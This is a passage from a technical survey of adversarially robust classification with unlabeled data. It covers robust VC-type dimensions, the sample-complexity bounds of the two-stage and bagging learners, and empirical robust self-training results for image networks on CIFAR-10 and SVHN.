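There are N pairs of inputs, each with a left and a right input whose perturbation sets overlap in a single point. Every classifier in F labels the left perturbation sets positive and the right ones negative, except possibly at the shared points. The classifiers differ only in how they label these N points, and F contains every combination of labels, so VC = N. But no classifier in F labels a left perturbation set entirely negative or a right one entirely positive. Since no perturbation set can be labeled both ways, VC_U = 0.

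Suppose some classifier in F has zero robust error. Then only one input of each pair can occur, because the shared point can't have the right label for both. The learner has to find out which one occurs and label the shared point to match.

A supervised learner knows this only for pairs from which it has seen an example. It guesses on the others and is wrong half the time. If N = 1,000 and all pairs are equally likely, its robust error is typically 18% after 1,000 labeled examples, and it needs about 3,900 to reach 1%. A learner with unlabeled inputs needs the same 3,900 inputs but no labels, since seeing a left input is enough to show that the shared point should be positive. As N grows, both learners need proportionally more inputs, but the second still needs no labels.

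Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro capture this difficulty with a third quantity, the robust shattering dimension, or RS_U. It is the largest k for which some points x₁, …, x_k satisfy two conditions. First, each x_i lies in the perturbation sets of two inputs, z_i⁺ and z_i⁻. Second, for every way of labeling the k points, some classifier in F labels all of B(z_i⁺) positive for each x_i labeled positive, and all of B(z_i⁻) negative for each x_i labeled negative. In the example, the shared points satisfy both conditions, so RS_U = N. RS_U is always at least VC_U, because setting both z_i⁺ and z_i⁻ equal to x_i gives the definition of VC_U, and it is always at most VC.

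Every supervised robust learner needs at least on the order of RS_U/ε labeled examples for some distribution. With unlabeled inputs, the lower bound on labels is only VC_U/ε, which the two-stage algorithm nearly matches. As in the Gaussian model, the method reduces the number of labels but not the total number of inputs, which must still be at least on the order of RS_U/ε unless the learner knows the input distribution from some other source.

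### Why the final classifier may have to lie outside F

Some problems can't be solved by any learner that must return a classifier from F, and unlabeled inputs don't always help. In one example, 300 inputs have perturbation sets that don't overlap, and every correct label is negative. Each classifier in F outputs "negative" almost everywhere, but 100 of the 300 inputs each have one perturbation that it labels "positive". F contains one classifier for each choice of these 100 vulnerable inputs. The data consist of 200 of the 300 inputs, and one classifier in F is robust on all of them.

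A learner that has seen 100 of the 200 inputs can choose a classifier that is robust on those 100 and on 100 others. But the 100 unseen inputs could be any of the remaining 200 candidates, so on average the classifier is robust on only 50 of the unseen inputs, and its robust error is 25%. The labels don't help because they are all the same. The constant negative classifier would be perfect, but it is not in F.

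Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro combine such problems of every size into a single F with VC = 1, so no finite sample is enough for a learner that must choose its classifier from F. Attias and colleagues point out that the proof also covers unlabeled samples. A learner that knows the whole input distribution does not face this limit, because it can pick the classifier that is robust on exactly the right 200 inputs. Ashtiani and colleagues had already proved in 2020 that a learner with this knowledge can learn within F in the realizable case. Attias and colleagues showed that it needs only on the order of VC_U/ε labels to do so.

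### When no classifier in F is perfectly robust

Let η be the lowest robust error in F. If η is above zero, the two-stage algorithm still works, but every step of the error bound gets worse.

- The intermediate classifier has a standard error of up to η + ε/3.
- Measured against its pseudo-labels, the best classifier in F has a robust error of up to 2η + ε/3, because it makes its own mistakes and also disagrees with wrong pseudo-labels.
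- The final classifier may be ε/3 worse than that, and going back to the true labels adds up to η + ε/3.

The robust error is guaranteed to be at most 3η + ε, using on the order of VC_U/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. With η = 2%, the guarantee is about 6%. With two classes, the better of the two constant classifiers already has a robust error of at most 50%, so the guarantee is useful only if η is below one sixth.

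Reaching an error of η + ε takes many more labels. Attias and colleagues state a lower bound of order RS_U/ε², the same as for supervised learning, which holds even if the learner knows the input distribution. In the realizable case, only one input of each pair occurs, and which one occurs determines the label of the shared point. If both occur, the classifier must make a robust error on one of them, and the learner needs their labels to tell which choice gives the smaller loss.

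For instance, suppose the left input has 70% of each pair's probability and the right one has 30%. The right input is always negative. The left input is positive in five out of seven pairs, chosen at random, and negative in the rest. The table shows the robust error on a pair for the best classifier in F and for the two best answers that a learner without labels from that pair can give.

| Answer | Left input is positive | Left input is negative | Average |
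|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier in F | 30% | 70% | 41% |
| Positive everywhere | 30% | 100% | 50% |
| Negative everywhere | 70% | 0% | 50% |

To match the 41%, the learner needs labels from about 30% of the pairs, so the number of labels grows in proportion to N. Yet VC_U is still zero, and the learner may know exactly how often each input occurs. (The example replaces the one in the proof sketch of Attias and colleagues, where the frequencies of the inputs give away the labels.)

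In the same example, if N is much larger than the number of labels, the robust error stays near 50%, or about 1.2η. Attias and colleagues claim a stronger limit. They say that with on the order of VC_U labels, no learner can in general guarantee a robust error below about 1.5η. Their sketch uses pairs on which the best classifier in F is wrong half the time and a random choice between the two options in F is wrong three quarters of the time. But a learner may also choose a classifier outside F, and one that gives the same answer on both perturbation sets is wrong only half the time on average. The sketch therefore supports the factor of 1.5 only for learners that choose classifiers from F.

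Attias and colleagues leave open what the best possible factor is. The algorithm achieves 3, and the example above rules out anything below 1.2.

A related difficulty arises in Ashtiani and colleagues' seven-input example, where knowing both error terms exactly did not reveal which classifier was more robust. They also prove that this problem can persist when F contains a classifier with zero standard error.

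### Drawing up a list of candidates first

The two-stage algorithm uses the labels first and the unlabeled inputs second. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) reverses the order, with a slightly easier goal. The adversary can move an input by a distance r, but the learner only has to do as well as the best classifier in F would against an adversary who can move inputs slightly farther, by (1 + γ)r, where γ is the tolerance.

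In the realizable case, their learner goes through all possible labelings of the unlabeled sample. For each labeling, it looks for a classifier in F that fits it robustly against the stronger adversary and, if one exists, adds that classifier to a list. It then uses the labeled examples to pick the best classifier on the list.

The list of labelings that F can fit robustly is much shorter than the list of all labelings. A sample of 1,000 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings, a number with 302 digits. But if VC_U for the stronger adversary is 3, Sauer's lemma implies that F can fit at most about 167 million of them robustly. The number of labels needed to choose from a list grows only with the logarithm of its length, and the natural logarithm of 167 million is about 19. In general, the labeled sample grows in proportion to this VC_U times log m, where m is the number of unlabeled inputs.

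The spectral method in the Gaussian model works in the same way, with a list of only two candidates, v and −v.

The tolerance prevents the failure in the example with 300 inputs, where a classifier was robust on every sampled input but vulnerable elsewhere. The learner lays a fine grid over the input space and scores the candidates only at grid points. Each input then has finitely many relevant perturbations, so robustness on a large enough sample carries over to new inputs. To classify a new input, the learner finds the nearest grid point and returns the chosen candidate's prediction there. This final classifier may not belong to F, but it is a slightly coarser version of one that does.

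The method is impractical to run because trying every labeling of even 100 inputs is infeasible. In the agnostic case, the list of candidates would also become too long, because a candidate need not be robust on every sampled input. Ashtiani and colleagues shorten the list by comparing candidates on the inputs where both are robust. If two candidates agree on all of these, the learner keeps only the one that is robust on more inputs. The learner's robust error is again guaranteed to be at most three times the lowest robust error plus ε, but that lowest error is now measured against the stronger adversary.

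### Supervised robust learning catches up

In 2022 the reduction in labels looked larger than it does now, because the known bounds for supervised robust learning were loose. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had proved that on the order of VC · VC*/ε labeled examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. VC* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. It is about as large as VC for linear classifiers, but it reaches 2^(VC+1) − 1 for some sets of classifiers, so the bound could be exponential in VC.

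Two papers removed this factor in 2026. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) proved that on the order of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε labeled examples are enough in the realizable case. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) proved the same bound independently and added an agnostic bound of (VC + log(1/δ))/ε². Montasser's agnostic bound is weaker by a factor of about the squared logarithm of the sample size. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bounds match those for ordinary learning, so in the worst case over distributions and adversaries, robust learning needs no more labeled examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

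Both papers use bagging, a classical technique that trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes their majority vote. For every subset of the training examples, Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner finds a classifier in F that makes the fewest robust mistakes on it, which is an idealized form of adversarial training. The final classifier returns the majority answer of these classifiers.

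The proof for the realizable case is short. Given m examples, we leave out one at a time, train classifiers on subsets of the others, and test their vote on the example left out. Let q be the number of examples on which the vote makes a robust mistake. For each of these q examples, we fix one perturbed copy that the vote gets wrong.

- At least half the classifiers trained without such an example are wrong on its perturbed copy. Half of all subsets leave the example out, so at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong there.
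- On average, a classifier is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q copies. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong on q/5 copies or more.
- A classifier trained with an example is right on all its perturbed copies. A subset can therefore produce a given set of q/5 or more mistakes only if it leaves out all the examples concerned, which is true of at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets.
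- By Sauer's lemma, F can produce at most (eq/VC)^VC different patterns of right and wrong answers on the q copies once q exceeds VC. (Here e is the number 2.718….)

Together, these facts give 1/16 ≤ (eq/VC)^VC · 2^(−q/5), which is impossible if q is more than 60 · VC. The average robust error in this test is therefore at most 60 · VC/m. A further vote over samples of different sizes turns this bound on the average into one that holds with high probability.

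The vote is essential because a single classifier from F can fail on any number of examples, as in the problem with 300 inputs. In that problem, each classifier has different weak points, and a perturbation that fools one rarely fools the majority.

The exponential factor still limits computation. Montasser uses on the order of VC* + log(1/δ) runs of idealized adversarial training, and proves that no learner relying on such runs can avoid this in general. For some sets F with VC* = 2^(VC+1) − 1, any learner with fewer than VC* runs has a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, however many examples it has. The runs are independent, so many computers can share the work. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting among adversarially trained networks might also reduce robust overfitting, but do not test this.

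### Which of the savings remain

Suppose VC = 20, VC* = 2²¹ − 1 and VC_U = 5. The table gives the sample sizes in the realizable case as multiples of 1/ε, leaving out constants, logarithms and δ.

| | Bounds known in 2022 | Bounds known in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, supervised robust learner | 42 million | 20 |
| Labels, two-stage algorithm without the stars | 20 | 20 |
| Labels, two-stage algorithm | 5 | 5 |
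| Unlabeled inputs, two-stage algorithm | 42 million | 20 |

The second row is for a simpler version of the algorithm that learns the intermediate classifier from F directly. Attias and colleagues described it as an exponential improvement over earlier results. It is no longer an improvement, because a supervised learner needs equally few labels and no unlabeled inputs.

Unlabeled data still lowers the dimension that determines how many labels are needed from VC to VC_U. In the example with N pairs, VC is N and VC_U is zero, and a lower bound proves that no supervised learner can close this gap. The semi-supervised algorithm also now needs fewer unlabeled inputs, because its last step can use the new supervised learner. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound for that learner improves when η is small, and the pseudo-labels guarantee that η is at most ε/3, so on the order of VC/ε unlabeled inputs are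 enough.

When VC_U is only moderately smaller than VC, constants and logarithms determine whether any savings in labels remain. The two-stage algorithm's label bound contains an extra factor of about log²(VC_U/ε) or log(1/δ), whichever gives the better bound. With VC_U = 5, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, these factors are about 39 and 3. Both were negligible next to 42 million, but even a factor of 3 cancels most of the fourfold difference between 5 and 20.

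VC can also overestimate how many labels a supervised learner needs against a particular adversary. Suppose an adversary can turn any input into any other, and F contains all classifiers. VC is infinite, but only the two constant classifiers can be robust, so one labeled example is enough in the realizable case. For a given F and adversary, the number of labels a supervised learner needs is between RS_U/ε and VC/ε, up to constants and the term for δ. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave finding a formula for the exact number as an open problem, so in general we also don't know how many labels unlabeled data saves.

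Earlier supervised bounds for learning with tolerance γ contained a term of order d · log(1 + 1/γ) for inputs in d dimensions, which grows as γ shrinks. Montasser's result needs no tolerance and has no such term. Tolerance still allows a simpler learner, which needs a single run of adversarial training instead of a vote.

### Why the gap in the Gaussian model is still there

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one family of distributions, robustness can take far more labeled examples than accuracy. This is consistent with the 2026 papers, which prove that robustness takes at most a constant factor more when each goal is measured on its own worst distribution.

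In the Gaussian model with d = 10⁸, n₀ = 1 and an adversary who can move each coordinate by ¼, the averaging classifier needs about ten labels for a standard error of 10⁻³ and about 860 for a robust error of 10⁻³. Linear classifiers in this dimension have a VC dimension of about 10⁸, so the distribution-free bound for the same target is of order 10¹¹ labels, ignoring constant factors. This bound applies to both standard and robust error, but it is so far above 10 and 860 that it cannot rule out a difference between the two label requirements.

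The worst distribution for ordinary learning places its inputs on d points with arbitrary labels, so a learner has to see most of the points. Robust learning is little harder there, since ordinary learning is already as hard as it can be. In the Gaussian model, every example carries information about the same vector μ, so learning an accurate classifier takes very few examples, and learning a robust one can take more.

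VC_U does not explain the success of self-training in the Gaussian model either. Gaussian inputs can lie anywhere in space, and the definition of VC_U allows any choice of inputs. If linear classifiers can label a set of inputs in every way, moving those inputs far enough apart makes perturbations of ¼ per coordinate negligible, so linear classifiers can label the whole perturbation sets in every way too. VC_U therefore equals VC, and the guarantee for the two-stage algorithm requires on the order of d/ε labels for a problem that self-training solves with one label.

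## How neural networks are trained on unlabeled inputs

Worst-case learning theory can assume a learner that searches all of F for the classifier with the fewest robust mistakes. Nobody can run that search for neural networks, so adversarial training approximates it. This training needs a target for every image, and unlabeled images come without the correct label that would normally be the target. The 2019 methods differ mainly in where they get a substitute target.

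### Fixed pseudo-labels

The target can come from an intermediate network that is trained only on the labeled images and then kept fixed. Carmon and colleagues define robust self-training for networks in three steps.

1. Train an intermediate network on the labeled images, without attacks.
2. Use it to assign a pseudo-label p_i to each unlabeled image x_i.
3. Train a final network to minimize

sum of L(x_i, y_i) over labeled images + w · sum of L(x_i, p_i) over unlabeled images.

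The loss L comes from TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues. Write q(y|x) for the probability that the network gives to label y on input x. Then

L(x, y) = −log q(y|x) + β · max KL( q(·|x) ‖ q(·|x′) ),

where the maximum runs over all x′ in B(x). The first term is the standard loss on the unmodified image. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

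KL( q(·|x) ‖ q(·|x′) ) = sum over y of q(y|x) · log( q(y|x) / q(y|x′) ).

The divergence is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for x and x′. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the first a probability of 90% on the unmodified image. The divergence is 0.23 if the worst perturbation lowers that probability to 60%, and 1.76 if it lowers it to 10%. Carmon and colleagues multiply the divergence by β = 6, so the penalty for instability quickly outweighs the standard loss, which is 0.11 here if the first class is correct. They approximate the maximum divergence with ten gradient steps.

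The pseudo-label appears only in the first term, so the attack does not depend on it. In the fixed-target method of Uesato and colleagues, the loss on an unlabeled image is the largest value of −log q(p_i|x′), so the attack lowers the predicted probability of the pseudo-label. The two methods are otherwise nearly identical.

The weight w keeps the unlabeled images from outweighing the labeled ones. Carmon and colleagues had ten times as many unlabeled images as labeled ones and set w = 0.1, which gave both sets equal influence. In practice, they drew half of every training batch from each set. Uesato and colleagues reduced the weight of web images to one eighth because they suspected that images unlike those in CIFAR-10 do more harm than wrong labels.

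Carmon and colleagues also trained a version that uses random noise instead of the worst perturbation. It classifies a new image by a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies. Researchers can then certify with high confidence that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length changes the answer, rather than only test particular attacks.

### The network's own current predictions

Since the KL term needs no pseudo-label, a learner could do without the intermediate network. In the online-target method of Uesato and colleagues, the loss on an unlabeled image is

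max KL( q̂(·|x) ‖ q(·|x′) ),

where q̂ is a frozen copy of the current network. Each update changes the prediction on x′ but treats the prediction on x as given. The target moves during training because every step uses a new copy.

Without freezing or fixed pseudo-labels, the networks of Uesato and colleagues learned to give every class the same probability on unlabeled images. This gave zero loss, but test accuracy stayed close to chance. Carmon and colleagues tried a similar method with and without freezing and found no difference. They used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, while many of Uesato and colleagues' experiments used 4,000, so the labeled images may have prevented this failure in their networks.

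A gradient attack on the KL divergence cannot move away from the unmodified image, because the divergence reaches its minimum at x′ = x, where its gradient is zero. Uesato and colleagues therefore attack the network's most likely label and use the KL divergence only to update the weights.

Zhai and colleagues use the most likely label for both purposes. Their loss on an unlabeled image is the largest value of −log q(ŷ|x′), where ŷ is the current network's most likely label for x. They multiply this loss by a weight between 0.1 and 0.3, and report that training has trouble converging when the weight is above 0.5. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with a weight of 0.3. The last column gives the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack.

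| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 labeled | 73.8% | 37.5% | 50.8% |
| 10,000 labeled, 40,000 unlabeled | 73.4% | 42.5% | 57.9% |
| 50,000 labeled | 85.4% | 50.0% | 58.5% |

The unlabeled images improved stability almost as much as labeled ones would have, but they did not improve standard accuracy. This lack of improvement in standard accuracy accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap in robust accuracy.

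These methods extend virtual adversarial training, an older technique that uses unlabeled data to improve standard accuracy. It searches for a harmful perturbation in a single step, which is too weak an attack for robustness. Uesato and colleagues adapted the technique to ℓ∞ perturbations, using one gradient step of length ε. Their ten-step online method outperformed this adaptation by 6.4 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on SVHN. When Zhai and colleagues trained with one step and 10,000 labels, standard accuracy rose to 78.6% but robust accuracy fell to 2.3%. Their usual step size was 2/255. If they kept that size, the single step covered only a quarter of the permitted distance, which would help explain the low robust accuracy.

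### Fixed and moving targets compared

Carmon and colleagues compared the two designs on the same network and the same 500,000 unlabeled images. Their consistency method drops the term −log q(p_i|x_i) for unlabeled images but is otherwise the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the pseudo-labels. The supervised row shows their best result for that network without unlabeled images.

| Method (2019 results) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Right but unstable |
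|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised TRADES | 84.5% | 54.1% | 30.4% |
| Consistency method | 83.2% | 56.5% | 26.7% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% | 27.2% |

Raghunathan and colleagues list 63.1% for robust self-training, which matches the result under a weaker attack. Both methods produced about the same reduction in the share of images that the network classifies correctly but not stably. The six-point advantage of fixed pseudo-labels comes entirely from higher standard accuracy.

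Carmon and colleagues also tried penalizing the entropy of the network's predictions for unlabeled images. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes, so the penalty should discourage the uniform predictions that Uesato and colleagues observed. On a smaller network, however, the penalty caused a different kind of collapse.

| Entropy weight | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive |
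|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5% | 53.6% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 77.9% | 52.9% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 60.0% | 43.4% | 72% |
| 3.0 | 19.1% | 15.4% | 81% |

The highest weight is only half the one implied by virtual adversarial training. As the weight grew, the network gave far fewer correct answers, though those it gave were more stable. The entropy and the KL term are both zero when a network confidently gives the same answer for every image, and the network in the last row seems to be moving in that direction.

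Carmon and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the advantage of fixed pseudo-labels. First, the labels may be accurate enough for the network to learn from directly. Their intermediate network classified 96.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, though its error rate on web images was probably higher. Second, a robustly trained network may never become accurate enough on unmodified images to improve by learning from its own predictions.

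The first explanation fits the theorems on self-training, which assume that the intermediate classifier is accurate and has not seen the unlabeled inputs. A moving target violates the assumption that the inputs are unseen, because the network has already trained on the images whose targets it now provides. The same problem arises in the Gaussian model when a learner labels one batch twice and reproduces its first pseudo-labels.

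The second explanation seems less complete. In the Gaussian model, the consistency method's 17% error rate would only about double the number of inputs needed. A more basic obstacle is that the KL term, like the stability term, does not favor the correct class.

Robust self-training combines the two targets, using a fixed label for the unmodified image and the network's own prediction for the perturbed one. Uesato and colleagues also got their best results by combining them. With 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, their online method raised robust accuracy by 12.9 points over supervised training, and adding fixed targets increased the gain to 21.7 points.

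### Soft labels chosen by the objective

Najafi and colleagues let the training objective assign labels to the unlabeled inputs. Their adversary shifts the whole data distribution and can move inputs by at most ε on average, so it can leave most inputs alone and move a few far. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average movement that turns one into the other.

Let η be the labeled share of the data, and let S be the dataset with soft labels filled in for the unlabeled inputs. The learner chooses both the weights θ and the soft labels to minimize

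max E_P[loss of θ] + ((1 − η)/λ) · (average entropy of the soft labels),

where the maximum runs over all distributions P within distance ε of S. The parameter λ is negative, so the second term rewards uncertainty. Carmon and colleagues penalized entropy, but in the network's predictions, not in the assigned labels.

To make this computable, Najafi and colleagues replace the budget with a price γ per unit of movement. In their experiments, the cost of a move is its squared Euclidean length, so the adversarial loss for a candidate label y is

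φ(x, y) = max over x′ of [ loss(x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² ].

A labeled input contributes φ(x, y) for its correct label. An unlabeled input contributes a soft minimum over all labels,

(1/λ) · log( average over y of e^(λφ(x, y)) ),

and each update weights label y in proportion to e^(λφ(x, y)). In this form λ can also be positive. The table shows an input whose three candidate labels have adversarial losses of 0.5, 2 and 3.

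| λ | Contribution to the objective | Weights of the three labels |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0.50 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| −1 | 1.33 | 77%, 17%, 6% |
| 0 | 1.83 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1 | 2.27 | 6%, 25%, 69% |
| +∞ | 3.00 | 0%, 0%, 100% |

Najafi and colleagues call negative values of λ optimistic because they make training favor the labels that the classifier already rates as likely. If the penalty for moving an input is infinite, so that no input moves, λ = −∞ gives ordinary pseudo-labeling and λ = −1 gives expectation–maximization. The method needs a lot of computation because it attacks every unlabeled input once per candidate label. With ten classes and 8% of the data labeled, training takes up to 9.3 times as much computation as the supervised version. A faster variant that uses only the most likely labels often worked better.

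Their Theorem 3 bounds the average loss under the worst shift within the budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

training objective + 2B√( log(1/δ)/(2n) ) + 2 · complexity.

Here n is the total number of labeled and unlabeled inputs, B is the largest possible loss, and the complexity is an adversarial version of the Rademacher complexity.

The bound requires a minimum share of labels, because a bad classifier can choose labels that make it look good. Suppose its true adversarial loss is higher than the best classifier's by g, but its self-chosen labels understate its loss by a more than they understate the best one's. Only a share 1 − η of the data has self-chosen labels, so its objective is higher by g − (1 − η)a. To keep this difference above a safety margin ζ, the learner needs

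η ≥ 1 − (g − ζ)/a.

With g = 0.5, ζ = 0.1 and a = 2, at least 80% of the data must have labels. With a = 0.5, 20% is enough.

The full definition also requires that, for the good classifiers, the contributions of unlabeled inputs are on average no lower than the true loss. In the table, λ = −1 meets this requirement for an input whose first label is correct, but not for one whose second or third label is correct. With λ = −∞ the contribution can never exceed the true loss, so the minimum share rises to 100% unless the best classifier's lowest-loss label is always correct. The Gaussian theorem, by comparison, still holds when the intermediate classifier is wrong a third of the time. With λ = +∞ the minimum share is zero, but the bound becomes loose.

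Najafi and colleagues do not estimate the minimum for any dataset, so their theorem does not give the number of labels a network needs. They also state that the complexity approaches zero as n grows for every set of classifiers with finite VC dimension, however strong the adversary. This is not true in general, because some sets with VC dimension 1 can make robust mistakes on any subset of arbitrarily many inputs. Where their formula holds, the complexity is proportional to (√η + K√(1 − η))/√n for K classes. With ten classes, this improves on using the labeled data alone only if less than about 1% of the data has labels, but in their experiments 1.4% to 8% of the data had labels.

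In those experiments, on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the method withstood attacks better than both its supervised counterpart and pseudo-labeling. It also beat virtual adversarial training on SVHN, but results on the other two datasets were mixed. The pseudo-labeling baseline used no adversarial training, so these results do not show whether soft labels are better than fixed ones. On MNIST, the error under attack jumped when λ changed from negative to positive, but otherwise depended little on the size of λ.

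### Choosing which unlabeled images to use

Researchers still use fixed pseudo-labels. Ghosh and colleagues follow the steps of robust self-training, including the TRADES loss, and describe adversarial training with extra unlabeled or generated images as the state of the art. Others still use consistency training, including Wang and colleagues in 2026.

Ghosh and colleagues favor images near the decision boundary. To find them, they run each image through the intermediate network and record the activations of the second-to-last layer. Their best method sorts these activations into clusters and measures each image's distance to the two nearest cluster centers. If the distances are almost equal, the image probably lies near a boundary. They also add images from further away, which prevents overfitting. When they used a fifth of the generated CIFAR-10 images, the best mix took 40% from near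 the boundary.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks from Croce and Hein. An epoch here means 50,000 training images, whatever the size of the dataset.

| Unlabeled images used | 500,000 web images | 1 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Random 20% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 20% with lowest-confidence predictions favored | 54.5% | 55.0% |
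| 20% selected by clustering | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| All, stopped after 100 epochs | 57.6% | 55.9% |
| All, trained to peak robustness | 58.6% | 58.4% |

Selecting images with low-confidence predictions was barely better than choosing them at random. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that networks are often overconfident and that this rule selects noisy outliers.

Selecting web images by clustering cut training time from 28.5 to 14.8 hours. However, training on all the images for the same 100 epochs gave almost the same robustness, so most of the time saved comes from stopping early. Selection reduces storage for web images, and with generated images it also improves robustness at equal training length.

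Ghosh and colleagues also adjusted the image generator to produce images near the boundary directly, which avoids generating a million images and discarding most of them. With 200,000 of these images, robust accuracy was 57.4%, and the whole process took 15.7 hours, including generation, compared with 19.1 hours with selection.

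## What image experiments show about replacing labels

In the Gaussian model, an input with a fairly reliable pseudo-label helps nearly as much as one with a true label. The most direct way to test this on images is to take a labeled dataset, hide most of the labels and train three networks. The first gets only the images that are still labeled, the second also gets the remaining images without labels, and the third gets all the images with their true labels.

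Carmon and colleagues ran this test on SVHN, which has 73,000 core images and 531,000 easier extra ones. Uesato and colleagues ran it on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with far fewer labels. The table shows their robust accuracies from 2019. The last column gives the gain from unlabeled images as a share of the gain from the same images with labels.

| Dataset and largest perturbation | Labeled images | Extra images | No extra images | Extra, unlabeled | Extra, labeled | Share of gain |
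|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 4/255 per pixel | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |
| SVHN, 2.6/255 per pixel | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.87 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.7% | 53.9% | 55.2% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.435 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 47.3% | 66.3% | 70.3% | 83% |

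Uesato and colleagues report higher shares for their two per-pixel results, 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on SVHN. Those figures match the ratios of the accuracies, 54.1/55.5 and 84.4/86.2, rather than shares of the improvement. Measured as a ratio, the CIFAR-10 network with no extra images would already have achieved 59%. Their appendix also reverses the table's order of 53.9% and 55.2%, but the 21-point gain it reports for unlabeled images fits only the table's order.

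The true labels made the most difference against the weaker of the two Euclidean attacks, where hiding them lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 1.3. They can matter much more when there is no attack. When Carmon and colleagues trained SVHN networks for standard accuracy, the core images alone gave 96.6%, adding the extra images with pseudo-labels gave 97.1%, and adding them with true labels gave 98.2%. The extra images therefore provided less than a third as much gain with pseudo-labels as with true labels. Using pseudo-labels instead of true labels lowered accuracy by 1.1 points in standard training, but lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points in adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern in their label-noise experiment.

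The SVHN test with 73,000 labels was an easy one, though, because almost any theory would predict a small gap between the two large training sets. The intermediate network mislabeled only 1.6% of the extra images, so the two sets had nearly identical labels. If the averaging rule from the Gaussian model carried over to ten classes and random errors, each pseudo-labeled image would count as about 0.96 of a labeled one.

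The tests with 1,000 and 4,000 labels are more demanding, but they used more labels than the table shows. Uesato and colleagues tuned the training schedule on a validation set of another 10,000 labeled images from each dataset, which someone with only 1,000 labels could not have done.

More recently, Ghosh and colleagues also compared pseudo-labels with true labels on SVHN and found a negligible difference.

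### Certified accuracy

Unlike these robust accuracies, certified accuracy doesn't depend on particular attacks, because it counts only images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given length. Carmon and colleagues measured it for the version of their method that trains with random noise. Each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. The table shows their SVHN results.

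| Euclidean length of perturbation | Core images only | Extra images, unlabeled | Extra images, labeled | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 89% |
| 0.22 | 80.2% | 84.5% | 84.9% | 91% |
| 0.435 | 65.0% | 69.7% | 70.0% | 94% |
| 0.555 | 55.0% | 59.5% | 59.8% | 94% |

The true labels add 0.3 to 0.4 points at every length. The share rises only because the unlabeled images help more against longer perturbations.

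On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabeled web images raised standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7% and certified accuracy against perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 0.435 from 58.6% to 63.8%. Changing every pixel by at most 2/255 produces a perturbation no longer than 0.435, so the guarantee also covers ℓ∞ attacks of that size. The certified gain does not depend on the strength of any attack, but it applies to perturbations a quarter the size of those in the usual CIFAR-10 test.

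### How few labels are enough

In the Gaussian model, robust self-training needs only enough labels to train a tolerable intermediate classifier. Carmon and colleagues tested this by hiding some CIFAR-10 labels and keeping all 550,000 images, so that only the number of labels and the quality of the pseudo-labels changed. With 8,000 labels, the final network was about as robust as the best network trained on all 50,000 labeled images alone. With 2,000 labels, it was only two points worse.

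Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of labels further. With 32,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 54.1% with 4,000 labels, 51.9% with 2,000 and 47.7% with 1,000. Even with 1,000 labels, robust accuracy was 15 points higher than with 4,000 labels and no unlabeled images.

The 8,000-label result depended indirectly on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, because Carmon and colleagues used a classifier trained on them to find suitable web images. They acknowledge this, but argue that the classifier merely stands in for a source of mostly relevant images and that a slightly worse one would have made little difference. That seems plausible for a classifier trained on 8,000 labels, but one trained on 2,000 might be much worse at picking out the right images from a large and mostly irrelevant collection.

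When labels are scarce, the quality of the pseudo-labels can also limit robustness. *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) reports experiments with 4,000 labels in which the intermediate network correctly labeled about 73% of the unlabeled CIFAR-10 images and 82% of the SVHN images. Deep co-training, in which two networks learn from each other, raised the share labeled correctly to 80–90% on CIFAR-10 and 89–92% on SVHN. Standard and robust accuracy then both clearly improved under two methods of adversarial training.

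This seems to conflict with the label-noise experiment of Uesato and colleagues, in which robust accuracy hardly changed until about 23% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The CIFAR-10 error rate of 27% is just above that threshold, but the SVHN rate of 18% is below it. However, deep co-training improves the pseudo-labels with unlabeled images, not extra labels. The result therefore counts more against using a plain intermediate classifier than against replacing labels.

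### Which images, and how many

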